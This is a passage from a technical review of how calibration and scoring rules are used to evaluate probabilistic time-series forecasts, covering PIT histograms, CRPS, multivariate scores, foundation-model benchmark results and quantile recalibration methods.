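Coverage over both horizons combined is exactly 90%, so PCE_pool is zero. Each horizon separately is off by 8 percentage points, so PCE_avg is 0.08. At 24 hours, the low forecasts are off by 18 points and the high ones by 2 in the opposite direction, so the average absolute error is 10 points. QCE_avg is therefore 0.09 and QCE_max is 0.10. Even though the pooled error is zero, an operator who sets tomorrow's reserves by the low forecasts would run short on 28% of those occasions instead of 10%.

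The study calls the difference between the first two errors the horizon gap (here 0.08) and the difference between the next two the conditioning gap (here 0.01). Such cancellation also occurs in practice. For one model of hourly traffic speeds, errors of up to 38 percentage points at particular times of day averaged out to a pooled error of 0.008.

The conditioned error is harder to estimate because predicted quantiles seldom repeat exactly. For each level and horizon, the study fits a non-decreasing curve of coverage against the predicted value, which avoids having to choose bins. This works well when coverage rises with the predicted value, as it does for the unfocused forecaster, but it can completely miss errors when coverage falls as the predicted value rises. Suppose a predicted median has 100% coverage when it is low and 0% when it is high, and the two cases are equally common. The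 true error is 0.5, but the best non-decreasing curve is a flat line at 50%, so the estimated error is zero.

All these errors treat each hour separately, so none of them checks the dependence between hours.

### Outcomes with point masses

The proof that PIT values are uniform assumes a continuous distribution. Solar power at night violates this assumption because it is always zero. A perfect forecast's distribution function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so all its quantiles are zero. The outcome is also zero, which counts as "at or below" every quantile, so coverage is 100% at every level. With the nine levels from 10% to 90%, the perfect forecast has a PCE of 0.5, the same as a daytime forecast whose quantiles are so high that every outcome falls below them.

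The warehouse's spare part shows the same effect, but less strongly. The correct quantiles are zero at levels up to 80%, each with 80% coverage, and five units at the 90% level, with 100% coverage. The correct forecast has a PCE of 0.32. Averaging over a mixed dataset weakens the effect, but conditioning on the predicted quantile isolates exactly the forecasts that equal the value at the point mass. So datasets of this kind produced the largest conditioning gaps in the foundation-model study.

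One remedy is to replace the equality with two inequalities. For a quantile q at level τ, the share of outcomes strictly below q should be at most τ, and the share at or below q should be at least τ. A forecast of zero for night-time solar power passes, because 0% of outcomes are below zero and 100% are at or below it. But such a wide range also allows many poor forecasts to pass.

The randomised PIT is a sharper tool. When the outcome y falls on a jump of the distribution function, the analyst draws the PIT value at random from the range of the jump:

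Z = F(y−) + U × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of a value strictly below y, and U is a fresh uniform draw between 0 and 1. Without a jump, this is the ordinary PIT value. For the spare part, a day without sales gets a random number between 0 and 0.8, and a day with five units sold gets one between 0.8 and 1. If the forecast is right, 80% of days are spread evenly over 80% of the range and 20% over the rest, so the histogram is flat. For solar power at night, Z is simply U.

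The general proof follows the same steps. For any p within the jump at y, Z is at most p in two cases. The first is that the outcome is below y, which has probability F(y−). The second is that the outcome equals y and U is at most (p − F(y−))/(F(y) − F(y−)). The outcome equals y with probability F(y) − F(y−), so the second case has probability p − F(y−), and the two probabilities add up to p.

Miscalibration still shows up in the histogram. If the part actually sells nothing on 70% of days, the histogram has a height of 0.875 below 0.8 and 1.5 above it, whereas a correct forecast gives a height of 1 throughout.

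Two analysts with the same data get slightly different histograms because of the random draws. Resin and colleagues cite several versions that avoid this. A simple one spreads each day without sales evenly over the range from 0 to 0.8 instead of drawing one number from it. For counts, they also discuss a newer check called double PIT calibration, which compares the distribution of the plain values F(Y) with the distribution the forecasts imply. This check and the randomised PIT each detect some faults that the other misses.

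Randomisation helps only if the forecast distribution also has a jump at the value where outcomes are tied. Many networks instead output a continuous distribution, or quantiles that are close to zero but not equal to it. For the spare part, moving the predicted 10% quantile from 0.001 units to −0.001 changes its coverage from 80% to 0%, because the quantile goes from above every outcome of zero to below them all. An analyst who finds a large calibration error in data with many zeros should first check how many of the outcomes are tied.

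## Sharpness and scoring rules

An 80% interval from 42 to 61 GW is more useful to a grid operator than one from 30 to 70 GW, if both contain the outcome 80% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so an analyst can compute it before seeing any outcome.

Sharpness is usually measured by the average width of the prediction intervals at a given level. In the simulation of the imaginary forecasters, where outcomes come from N(μ, 1), the ideal forecaster knows μ and issues 90% intervals 3.29 wide. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues N(0, 2), with 90% intervals 4.65 wide. Both are auto-calibrated, so no calibration check based only on the forecasts and outcomes can show that one is better than the other.

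Widths in gigawatts can't be compared with widths in units sold, so Adler and colleagues divide the width of each interval by the gap between the same two quantiles of the observed values. A scaled width of 1 means the interval is as wide as the spread of the data. On a series of pure noise, where 1 is the best a forecaster can do, five foundation models had average scaled widths between 0.98 and 1.05, while ARIMA, a classical statistical model, averaged 2.03.

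Interval width is a poor measure of sharpness when a distribution has two peaks. On the cold-front day, demand will be close to either 44 or 58 GW. The central 80% interval of the true distribution is 17.4 GW wide, only slightly narrower than the 18.7 GW interval of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. But two separate ranges with a total width of 10.3 GW also contain 80% of the probability.

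### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, since anyone can issue narrow intervals. Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, but they did not specify which kind of calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) credits Tsyplakov with proving that the principle holds for auto-calibrated forecasts. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, across all occasions on which it gives the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Among such forecasts, the sharper ones have better average scores.

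However, hardly any real forecaster is auto-calibrated. Pohle's example is a "noisily informed" forecaster, who observes μ with an independent Gaussian error. Suppose the error has variance ½ and the forecaster ignores it, issuing a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on the noisy observation. The resulting 80% intervals are 29% narrower than the climatological forecaster's but contain only 70% of outcomes. The principle therefore rules out this forecaster and accepts the climatological one.

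A shopkeeper might well choose differently. Suppose the simulated outcome is daily sales, in hundreds of items above the usual level, and the shopkeeper buys each item for 2, sells it for 10 and stocks the predicted 80% quantile. With the climatological forecasts, missed sales and unsold items cost 396 a day on average. With the noisy forecasts they cost 347, even though the predicted 80% quantile covers only 75% of outcomes. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) notes more generally that in some applications a sharper forecast can be worth more even if it is less well calibrated.

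The result depends on the quantile. At the 99.9% level, the noisy forecaster's pinball loss is 13% higher than the climatological forecaster's, and outcomes exceed its quantile almost six times as often as they should. A grid operator planning for rare shortages would be better off with the climatological forecasts. Correcting the noisy forecasts is better than using either set unchanged. A forecaster who knows the variance of the error can shrink the observed value by a third and widen the distribution, which restores calibration and cuts the shopkeeper's cost to 323.

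### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. It assigns a penalty S(F, y) to a predictive distribution F when the outcome is y, and the analyst averages the penalties over a test set. The rule is proper if, whatever distribution G the outcomes follow, no forecast F has a lower expected penalty than G itself, so forecasters can expect no gain from misreporting their beliefs. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than G has a higher expected penalty.

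Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's reward equals the probability they gave to whatever happens, and demand has a 70% chance of staying below 55 GW. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but reporting 100% earns 0.7, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

The CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and the proof is short. The score is

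CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. At every threshold x, the score compares the predicted probability of staying at or below x with what happened, and squares the difference. If the true probability is G(x), the expected squared difference is

(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero when F(x) = G(x) and positive otherwise. The expected CRPS is the integral of their sum over x, so it is smallest when F and G agree everywhere.

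### Four common scores

**The log score** is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome. It is the training loss of networks that output densities. It can only score forecasts that have a density, and it is infinite when the forecast ruled out the outcome. The piecewise-linear forecast through 42, 50 and 61 GW ended at 70 GW, so a single hour with demand of 71 GW would make its average log score infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

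**The interval score** needs only the two ends of an interval. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

and just the width u − l if the interval contains the outcome. For the 80% interval from 42 to 61 GW, α is 0.2, so every gigawatt outside the interval costs 10. With demand at 57 GW the score is 19, and with demand at 70 GW it is 19 + 90 = 109. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two ends. In the second case those losses are 2.8 and 8.1, and ten times their sum is again 109.

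**The CRPS** is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels. To see why, write each pinball loss as a sum over the thresholds between the predicted quantile and the outcome. For a quantile q below y, the loss τ(y − q) gives every threshold x between them a weight of τ. For a quantile above y, the weight is 1 − τ. Now take one threshold x and add up the weights from all levels. If x is below the outcome, the levels that count are those whose quantile lies below x, which run from 0 to F(x). They contribute

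∫₀^F(x) τ dτ = F(x)²/2.

If x is above the outcome, the levels from F(x) to 1 contribute (1 − F(x))²/2. Doubling these contributions and integrating over x gives the definition of the CRPS.

An analyst who has only a few quantiles can therefore approximate the CRPS by twice the average pinball loss at those levels. For the demand forecast and an outcome of 57 GW, the pinball losses at 10%, 50% and 90% are 1.5, 3.5 and 0.4 GW. Twice their average is 3.6 GW, compared with an exact CRPS of 3.8 GW for the chain of straight segments. The approximation depends on the choice of levels, so scores from different grids are not comparable. For the ideal forecaster, the nine levels from 10% to 90% give 0.617 on average, while the CRPS is 0.564, because the grid leaves out the extreme levels, where losses are small.

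The **weighted quantile loss** (WQL) is twice the pinball loss, summed over quantile levels and time steps, then divided by the sum of the absolute values of the outcomes. Some analysts average over the levels instead, which changes the scale but not the ranking of forecasts. For the single outcome of 57 GW, the averaged version is 3.6/57, or 6.3%.

### Scores of the imaginary forecasters

In the form used to train ensembles, the CRPS is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast is auto-calibrated, the outcome is another independent draw from it, so the two expected distances are equal and the expected score is ½E|X − X′|. This measures the forecast's spread, so the sharper of two auto-calibrated forecasters has the better score. For a Gaussian forecast, the expected score is the standard deviation divided by √π. The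 table adds the sign-reversed forecaster, who issues N(−μ, 1).

| Forecaster | Average width of 90% intervals | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 0.614 | 1.522 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 0.632 | 1.530 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 0.798 | 1.766 |
| Sign-reversed | 3.29 | 1.390 | 3.419 |

Both scores identify the ideal forecaster, which the PIT histograms could not do. They also rank Hamill's forecaster, who narrowly fails probabilistic calibration, above the unfocused forecaster, who satisfies it exactly. Of the three forecasters other than the ideal one, the climatological forecaster meets the strictest standard of calibration but has the worst score.

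### Splitting a score into three parts

A poor score can come from misleading probabilities or from a lack of information. Gneiting and Resin and Pohle separate the two by writing the average score as

miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always issues the overall distribution of outcomes. A forecast can be corrected by replacing it with the true distribution of outcomes on the occasions when it is issued. Discrimination, which Pohle calls resolution, is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the overall distribution. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the corrected ones. Neither discrimination nor miscalibration can be negative if the score is proper.

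In the simulation, uncertainty under the CRPS is 0.798 for everyone. The other parts, up to rounding, are as follows.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.234 | 0.564 |
| Noisily informed | 0.046 | 0.146 | 0.697 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Sign-reversed | 0.826 | 0.234 | 1.390 |

The sign-reversed forecasts contain as much information as the ideal ones, and anyone who noticed the mistake could recover all of it by reversing the sign again, but the climatological forecasts contain none of this information.

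Estimating the parts from data is harder, because the analyst has to know how outcomes are distributed after each forecast, and the same full distribution is seldom forecast twice. It is feasible for forecasts of a single quantile or mean. Pohle fits a smooth curve of outcomes against forecasts, and Gneiting and Resin fit a non-decreasing one, which guarantees that neither estimated part is negative.

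Pohle applied the method to economic forecasts. The mean forecasts of inflation and growth in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters showed no sign of miscalibration. They were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, entirely because of lower discrimination. In quantile forecasts derived from the Bank of England's published distributions, discrimination also fell towards zero as the horizon grew, and beyond that point miscalibration often rose. Recalibration could reduce the miscalibration but not restore the lost discrimination.

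### Whether a score can measure calibration

A low CRPS or WQL doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, though developers often cite it as evidence. If the variance of the noisily informed forecaster's error is 0.9 instead of ½, the 80% intervals contain only 65% of outcomes, yet the expected CRPS is 0.795, slightly better than the 0.798 of the perfectly calibrated climatological forecaster.

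Chung and colleagues prove a more general result about the pinball loss. For any finite dataset and any set of predicted quantiles with exactly the right coverage on it, there is another set with a lower loss and worse coverage. Suppose the predicted 90% quantile is 61 GW on each of ten days, and demand stays below it on nine and reaches 70 GW on the tenth. Raising only the tenth day's forecast to 71 GW cuts that day's loss from 8.1 to 0.1 but moves coverage from the correct 90% to 100%.

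The proof is correct, but it relies on changing the forecast after the outcome is known. It does not conflict with propriety, which concerns expected scores, and an operator would have preferred the altered forecast. The paper's experiments are more worrying. In one, on simulated data, the pinball loss on test data kept falling during training while calibration on the same data worsened, and the network's final forecasts were narrower than the true noise. Chung and colleagues conclude that the loss's balance between calibration and sharpness is arbitrary and depends on how flexible the model is. They propose a training loss that lets the user set the balance.

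On eight standard regression datasets, none of them a forecasting benchmark, a network trained on the pinball loss was often the sharpest method but was less well calibrated than the alternatives. On seven of the eight datasets, the best-calibrated method was one that estimated quantiles from neighbouring data points and then fitted a model to them. It also had the best pinball loss on the test data, although it was not trained on that loss. This result is stronger evidence against training flexible networks on the pinball loss than against using the loss to compare finished forecasts.

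Adler and colleagues object to its use for comparison too. On one of their datasets, glucose readings taken every five minutes from 16 people, ARIMA had the lowest WQL, 56.3, just ahead of TiRex with 56.6. But its PCE, the average gap between nominal and observed coverage, was 0.141, compared with 0.031 to 0.050 for the five foundation models. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as those of most foundation models and contained far more outcomes than their nominal coverage implied. Across series, WQL and a scaled version of the interval score both tended to follow the accuracy of the median forecast.

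If a forecaster's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the forecaster issues Gaussian distributions with standard deviation rσ, the expected CRPS is proportional to σ × (√(2(1 + r²)) − r).

| Predicted spread as a share of the true spread (r) | Coverage of 80% intervals | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 3% |
| 1 | 80% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 16% |

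Intervals that are 50% too wide raise the score by only 5%, and reducing forecast errors by about 5% offsets that. When models differ in accuracy by more than a few per cent, the more accurate one will usually rank higher.

The reply is that calibration error on its own is easier to satisfy and rewards the wrong thing. The climatological forecaster, for example, has a PCE of zero but is of little use. Both groups accept this. Adler and colleagues report the scaled width next to the PCE, and Chung and colleagues warn that a network trained on their calibration term alone may learn only the overall distribution of outcomes. On the glucose data, four of the five foundation models had scaled widths between 0.91 and 1.00, so their good calibration came with intervals about as wide as the spread of the readings. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*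 shows that pooled calibration error also fails to detect some other problems.

Adler and colleagues are right that WQL shouldn't be read as a measure of calibration, but that doesn't mean it ranked ARIMA wrongly. A model that scores competitively despite a large calibration error probably has useful information in its forecasts, and narrowing ARIMA's intervals might well have put it clearly ahead. Someone choosing a model to recalibrate should look at the score first, but anyone who has to use the intervals unchanged also needs to know their coverage.

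### Averaging over series of different sizes

Benchmarks average scores over many series, and the averaging method can change which model ranks first. Suppose two models each forecast both national demand, averaging 50,000 MW, and a small town's demand, averaging 50 MW.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, national | 1,000 MW | 1,050 MW |
| CRPS, town | 10 MW | 5 MW |
| Average CRPS | 505 MW | 527.5 MW |
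| Total CRPS divided by total demand | 2.02% | 2.11% |
| Average of the two percentages | 11% | 6% |

Model A has the lower average CRPS because the town contributes little to the average. It also scores better if the analyst pools both series before dividing, as a WQL over a whole dataset does. If the analyst divides within each series and then averages, model B scores clearly better, because its error for the town is half as large. The first ranking suits a national operator, who cares about total megawatts, while the second suits a company that sells forecasts to many towns and cares about the typical series.

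Because WQL divides by the size of the outcomes, its value for a temperature forecast depends on whether the data are in Celsius or Kelvin, and it is undefined for a spare part with no sales in the test period. Many benchmarks divide by the score of a simple baseline instead, but the result then depends on the kind of average used. Suppose model C has half of model D's score on one series and twice its score on another. C's ratios with D as the baseline are 0.5 and 2, and D's ratios with C as the baseline are 2 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 in both cases, so each model looks 25% worse than the other, while the geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

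The log score largely avoids the problem. Changing the units of a series adds the same constant to every model's log score, so the differences between models stay the same.

### Scores for whole paths

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths, and so takes account of how successive values depend on each other. For an observed path y and independent simulated paths X and X′, it is

E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

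where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two paths, treated as points with one coordinate per time step. With a single step, this is the CRPS. The score is strictly proper, so in expectation the true joint distribution always wins. The margin can be small, however.

Suppose electricity demand on each of two successive days is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 50 GWh, and the correlation between the days is 0.8. If a forecaster gets both daily distributions right but treats the days as independent, two-day demand exceeds the predicted 90% quantile 17% of the time instead of 10%. The expected energy score rises only from 42.2 to 43.4 GWh, or 3%. It would rise by the same amount if the forecaster got the correlation right but made both days' distributions about a third too narrow.

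The variogram score looks at dependence more directly. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) adopts it because of the energy score's weakness. It compares the observed differences between time steps with the predicted ones:

Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of steps, the weights wᵢⱼ set how much each pair counts, and p is a power such as 0.5, 1 or 2. An analyst can estimate the expectation by averaging over simulated paths. In the two-day example with p = 0.5, the expected score more than doubles when the forecaster ignores the correlation. A forecaster who treats the days as independent greatly overstates the change from one day to the next, and that change is all the score looks at. For the same reason it has a blind spot: adding 100 GWh to every simulated path leaves it unchanged. It is proper but not strictly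 proper, and it needs the CRPS or the energy score beside it.

A simpler option is to score the quantity of interest with the CRPS, but the penalty for ignoring correlation depends on the quantity. In the same example, ignoring the correlation raises the CRPS by under 2% for the two-day total and by 23% for the day-to-day change.

Published simulations mostly agree that the energy score distinguishes poorly between right and wrong dependence. Pinson and Tastu concluded this in 2013, and *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeats their simulation and finds the same pattern, while the variogram score changes by about 25% in the same setting. The study also tests a score designed to respond more strongly to dependence. This score shows much larger percentage changes, but it is not necessarily better at telling forecasts apart. That depends on how large the score difference between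 two forecasters is relative to how much the difference varies from one occasion to the next.

By that standard, even the variogram score can require a lot of data. In the two-day example, an ordinary test of the average score difference would need about 23 independent pairs of days for an 80% chance of detecting that the forecaster ignored the correlation. If the forecaster assumed a correlation of 0.7, detecting the error with the same probability would take about 500 pairs, or nearly three years of data.

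*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) compares four scores on financial data, using competing models of which one is true. The energy score was generally the worst at separating the models. The variogram score with p = 2 sometimes separated them strongly but was prone to ranking a wrong model above the true one. With p = 0.5, it had the lowest error rate throughout. The study recommends using several scores together. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) reports a power analysis of five proper scores against 19 types of forecasting error and maps where each score reliably detects the error. An analyst who finds no difference between two path models should therefore first check whether the chosen score could have detected one with the number of paths and test windows available.

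## How well calibrated current forecasters are, and what recalibration repairs

Forecasting competitions tested prediction intervals on a large scale before foundation models existed. The M4 competition of 2018 asked for 95% intervals for 100,000 series. The organisers judged them by a scaled interval score and by the absolute coverage difference, which is the gap between nominal and actual coverage. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) later applied the absolute coverage difference to the same data. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network produced the best intervals in the competition.

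In the M5 competition of 2020, decision trees did better than neural networks. Entrants in the quantile contest forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, for 42,840 series of Walmart sales (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, *The M5 uncertainty competition*, 2022). According to *Forecasting with trees* (2021), gradient-boosted trees dominated the top ranks for both point and quantile forecasts. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes the third-placed quantile entry, which combined the two methods. In earlier M competitions, classical statistical methods had usually been more accurate than machine learning.

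The M5 result was partly due to weak benchmarks. The statistical benchmarks took their quantiles from a Gaussian, although daily sales of one product in one shop are small counts with many zeros. The competition also ranked entries by pinball loss, which mixes accuracy with calibration, so the ranking doesn't show how often the winners' intervals contained the outcome.

### Five foundation models on six datasets

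Adler and colleagues measured the calibration of five foundation models with quantile outputs (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) without fitting them to the test data. They compared these models with ARIMA and a neural network called N-BEATS, which they fitted to each dataset. The data were online reviews, M5 sales, glucose readings, heart rates, crimes and patents.

The foundation models had a PCE (the average gap between nominal and observed coverage) near or below 0.05 on every dataset except patents, where every method had a large PCE. ARIMA and N-BEATS were generally worse, and no foundation model was clearly the best. For reviews, sales and crimes, PCE stayed near or below 0.05 even 64 steps ahead.

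PCE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, so Adler and colleagues also subtracted each interval's actual coverage from its nominal coverage and averaged the differences over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive result means the forecasts are overconfident. For example, if those intervals contain 15%, 33%, 52% and 74% of outcomes, the result is 6.5 percentage points. ARIMA and N-BEATS were consistently underconfident. The foundation models showed no consistent bias, except on patents, where every method was overconfident. Image classifiers and language models, by contrast, are often overconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training loss, since the pinball loss rewards correct quantiles.

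To test whether the type of output matters, they also kept each model's trained network and fitted new output layers to it, all on the same data. Quantiles, a Student-t distribution and a mixture of distributions were about equally well calibrated, but Gaussian outputs were worse and consistently underconfident. Heavy tails could explain this. Suppose demand errors have a standard deviation of 2 GW on nine days in ten and 10 GW on the tenth, and the network can't predict which days are which. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood has a standard deviation of 3.7 GW, and its 80% interval contains 92% of outcomes. A Student-t can combine a narrow centre with long tails. In this test, a parametric output could be well calibrated if its family was flexible enough.

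These results are for forecasts that a model makes in a single pass. The overconfidence described earlier appeared when Adler and colleagues fed outputs back in as inputs to forecast further ahead.

### Fourteen models on GIFT-Eval

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, covers more models and far more data. It tests 14 models on the short-horizon tasks of 55 GIFT-Eval dataset configurations, each a dataset at one sampling frequency. The table shows eight of them. The pooled error combines all future steps before comparing coverage with the nominal level, while the horizon-wise error treats each step separately. The conditioned error separates forecasts both by step and by their predicted quantile.

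| Model | Output | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Mixture | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
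| Sundial | Flow matching | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Across all models and datasets, the horizon-wise error was on average 40% larger than the pooled error. Even for TiRex, the error at each dataset's worst step averaged 0.15. Output type alone doesn't explain the ranking, since TabPFN-TS and Chronos-T5 both output bins but differ widely.

Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Drawing 500 paths instead of 100 changed its errors by at most 0.002, so the shortfall was not caused by drawing too few paths.

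Moirai-Small produced the Seattle traffic forecasts mentioned earlier, in which errors of up to 38 percentage points averaged out to a pooled error of 0.008. Their horizon-wise error over the 48 hours was 0.098.

Errors in high forecasts also cancelled errors in low ones. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of traffic speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. Both sets of forecasts were too extreme, and the study found the same pattern in other models and datasets. The unfocused forecaster has the same fault, because an unusually high prediction is often partly a mistake.

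Calibration worsened at longer horizons. On 21 configurations with tasks of different lengths, lengthening the forecast from about 49 to 737 steps raised the average pooled error from 0.056 to 0.097 and the error at the worst step from 0.130 to 0.297.

Coverage errors in the tails should be compared with the tail probability itself. At the 99% level, the average coverage error was about 0.01 for Moirai-Base and Chronos-2, compared with 0.09 to 0.10 at the median. But outcomes should exceed the 99% quantile only 1% of the time, so with an error of 0.01, a grid operator who relied on that quantile could run short twice as often as planned. Sundial's error at the 99% level was 0.128.

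### Why the two verdicts differ

Adler and colleagues conclude that foundation models are well calibrated, and the 14-model study concludes that miscalibration is widespread, but their measurements differ much less than their conclusions. Both tested Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, whose pooled errors on GIFT-Eval, 0.050 to 0.052, are close to what Adler and colleagues found on most of their datasets. The largest errors on GIFT-Eval come from Chronos-T5 and Sundial, which Adler and colleagues didn't test.

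Adler and colleagues also compared the models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, whereas the 14-model study compares them only with perfect coverage. A model can be better calibrated than ARIMA and still have coverage that is off by 8 percentage points at a typical step.

The data also differ. GIFT-Eval includes solar power, which is always zero at night, and a car-parts dataset in which 79% of values are zero. Even a perfect forecast has a large measured calibration error on such data, so part of the reported miscalibration may come from the measure. The measure can't explain the Seattle result, where the pooled error was tiny.

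The results support using the better models' intervals as a reasonable first estimate at short range, when the user cares about average coverage over many steps. Relying on the interval for one particular hour would require checking that hour's record first. Both studies found substantial errors in forecasts hundreds of steps ahead.

### Newer models and Texas electricity prices

Meyer and colleagues published coverage results for their own model, t0-alpha, in September 2026. Pooled across all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, its 80% intervals contained 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 47.8%. Exactly half of the outcomes fell below the median, and none of the 11 quantile levels they checked was off by more than 1.4 percentage points.

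These figures are not comparable with an error of 0.05, although they look much better. Meyer and colleagues combined outcomes from all tasks before comparing coverage with the nominal level, so intervals that are too wide for one dataset can offset intervals that are too narrow for another. The 14-model study averages absolute errors computed within each dataset.

Meyer and colleagues also ran three competitors on a subset of 12 tasks. The 80% intervals contained 79.8% of outcomes for t0-alpha, 79.4% for TiRex, 78.3% for Toto and 74.4% for Chronos-2. Chronos-2's 10% quantile was too high, with 15.8% of outcomes below it.

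An outside test gave less favourable results. Macrocosm, a company that models the US grid, forecast hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026, issuing each day's forecast at 9 a.m. the day before.

| Model | Coverage of 80% intervals | CRPS ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 82% | 10.94 |
| Chronos-2 | 75% | 11.11 |
| t0-beta | 75% | 11.37 |
| t0-alpha | 74% | 11.50 |
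| TiRex-2 | 76% | 12.08 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 81% | 13.26 |

The t0 models' intervals covered some price peaks but missed the extreme spikes. These misses matter more to a company that has to buy power during a spike than the average coverage suggests. TimesFM-2.5 had almost exactly the right coverage but the worst CRPS, so its intervals were reliable but not very informative.

### How recalibration works

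Recalibration corrects the probability levels of a trained model's quantiles and leaves the model itself unchanged. Suppose a model's noon demand forecasts are too narrow. The analyst takes past forecasts for periods the model didn't train on and counts how many outcomes fell at or below each predicted quantile. The table shows the results next to tomorrow's forecast, which follows straight segments through 42, 50 and 61 GW.

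| Nominal level | Tomorrow's quantile | Observed coverage (isotonic) | Platt scaling | Smoothed PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 GW | 10% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 42 GW | 16% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 50 GW | 52% | 50.5% | 51.9% |
| 90% | 61 GW | 82% | 83.6% | 82.6% |
| 95% | 65.5 GW | 90% | 89.8% | 90.3% |

**Isotonic recalibration** relabels each forecast quantile with the share of past outcomes that fell below it. On past days, 10% of outcomes fell below the nominal 5% quantile, so tomorrow's nominal 5% quantile, 39 GW, becomes the 10% quantile. Likewise, 65.5 GW becomes the 90% quantile. The 80% interval therefore runs from 39 to 65.5 GW. The original ran from 42 to 61 GW, and intervals built the same way contained only 66% of past outcomes. The analyst interpolates between the listed levels. "Isotonic" means that the map from old levels to new ones never decreases, so the quantiles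 stay in order.

**Platt scaling** fits a smooth curve with two parameters to the observed coverages. For a nominal level τ, the new level is

σ(a · log(τ/(1 − τ)) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The best fit here has a = 0.73 and b = 0.02. A value of a below 1 pulls every level towards 50%, which corrects forecasts that are too narrow, while b corrects forecasts that are too high or too low.

**The smoothed PIT method** replaces each level τ with the average of σ(100(τ − uᵢ)) over the PIT values u₁, …, uₙ of past forecasts. Without smoothing, each PIT value would count as 1 if it was below τ and 0 if it was above. The function σ replaces that jump with a short slope. The column in the table assumes that PIT values are spread evenly between the listed levels.

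The three methods give similar results within the range of levels used to fit them, because they estimate the same coverage curve, but they differ outside it. The 14-model study fitted each method to the levels from 10% to 90% and applied it to the 1% and 99% quantiles of four models. At the 99% level, the average coverage error was 0.053 before recalibration. Isotonic recalibration, which is flat outside the fitted range, raised this error to 0.106, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.027. When the study also fitted the methods to the tail levels, isotonic recalibration was the most accurate.

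### How much it helps

To test these methods as a user would apply them, the study fitted one recalibration map for each model and dataset on the earliest 20% of forecast windows and measured errors on the later windows. It used the 42 configurations with at least 50 windows. It then repeated the test with calibration windows drawn at random from the whole period. The table shows the average reductions in error from isotonic recalibration.

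| Error | Fitted on the past | Fitted on random windows |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 37% | 67% |
| Horizon-wise | 19% | 35% |
| Conditioned | 15% | 24% |

Forecasters can't use random windows in practice, because many of them come from after the forecasts that need correcting. Random windows probably give better results because they resemble the test period more closely, so the difference between the columns is a rough measure of how much drift worsens the results. In 11 of the 42 configurations, each series had only one window, so the study fitted the map on other series instead of earlier data. The averages therefore probably understate the effect of drift in the other 31.

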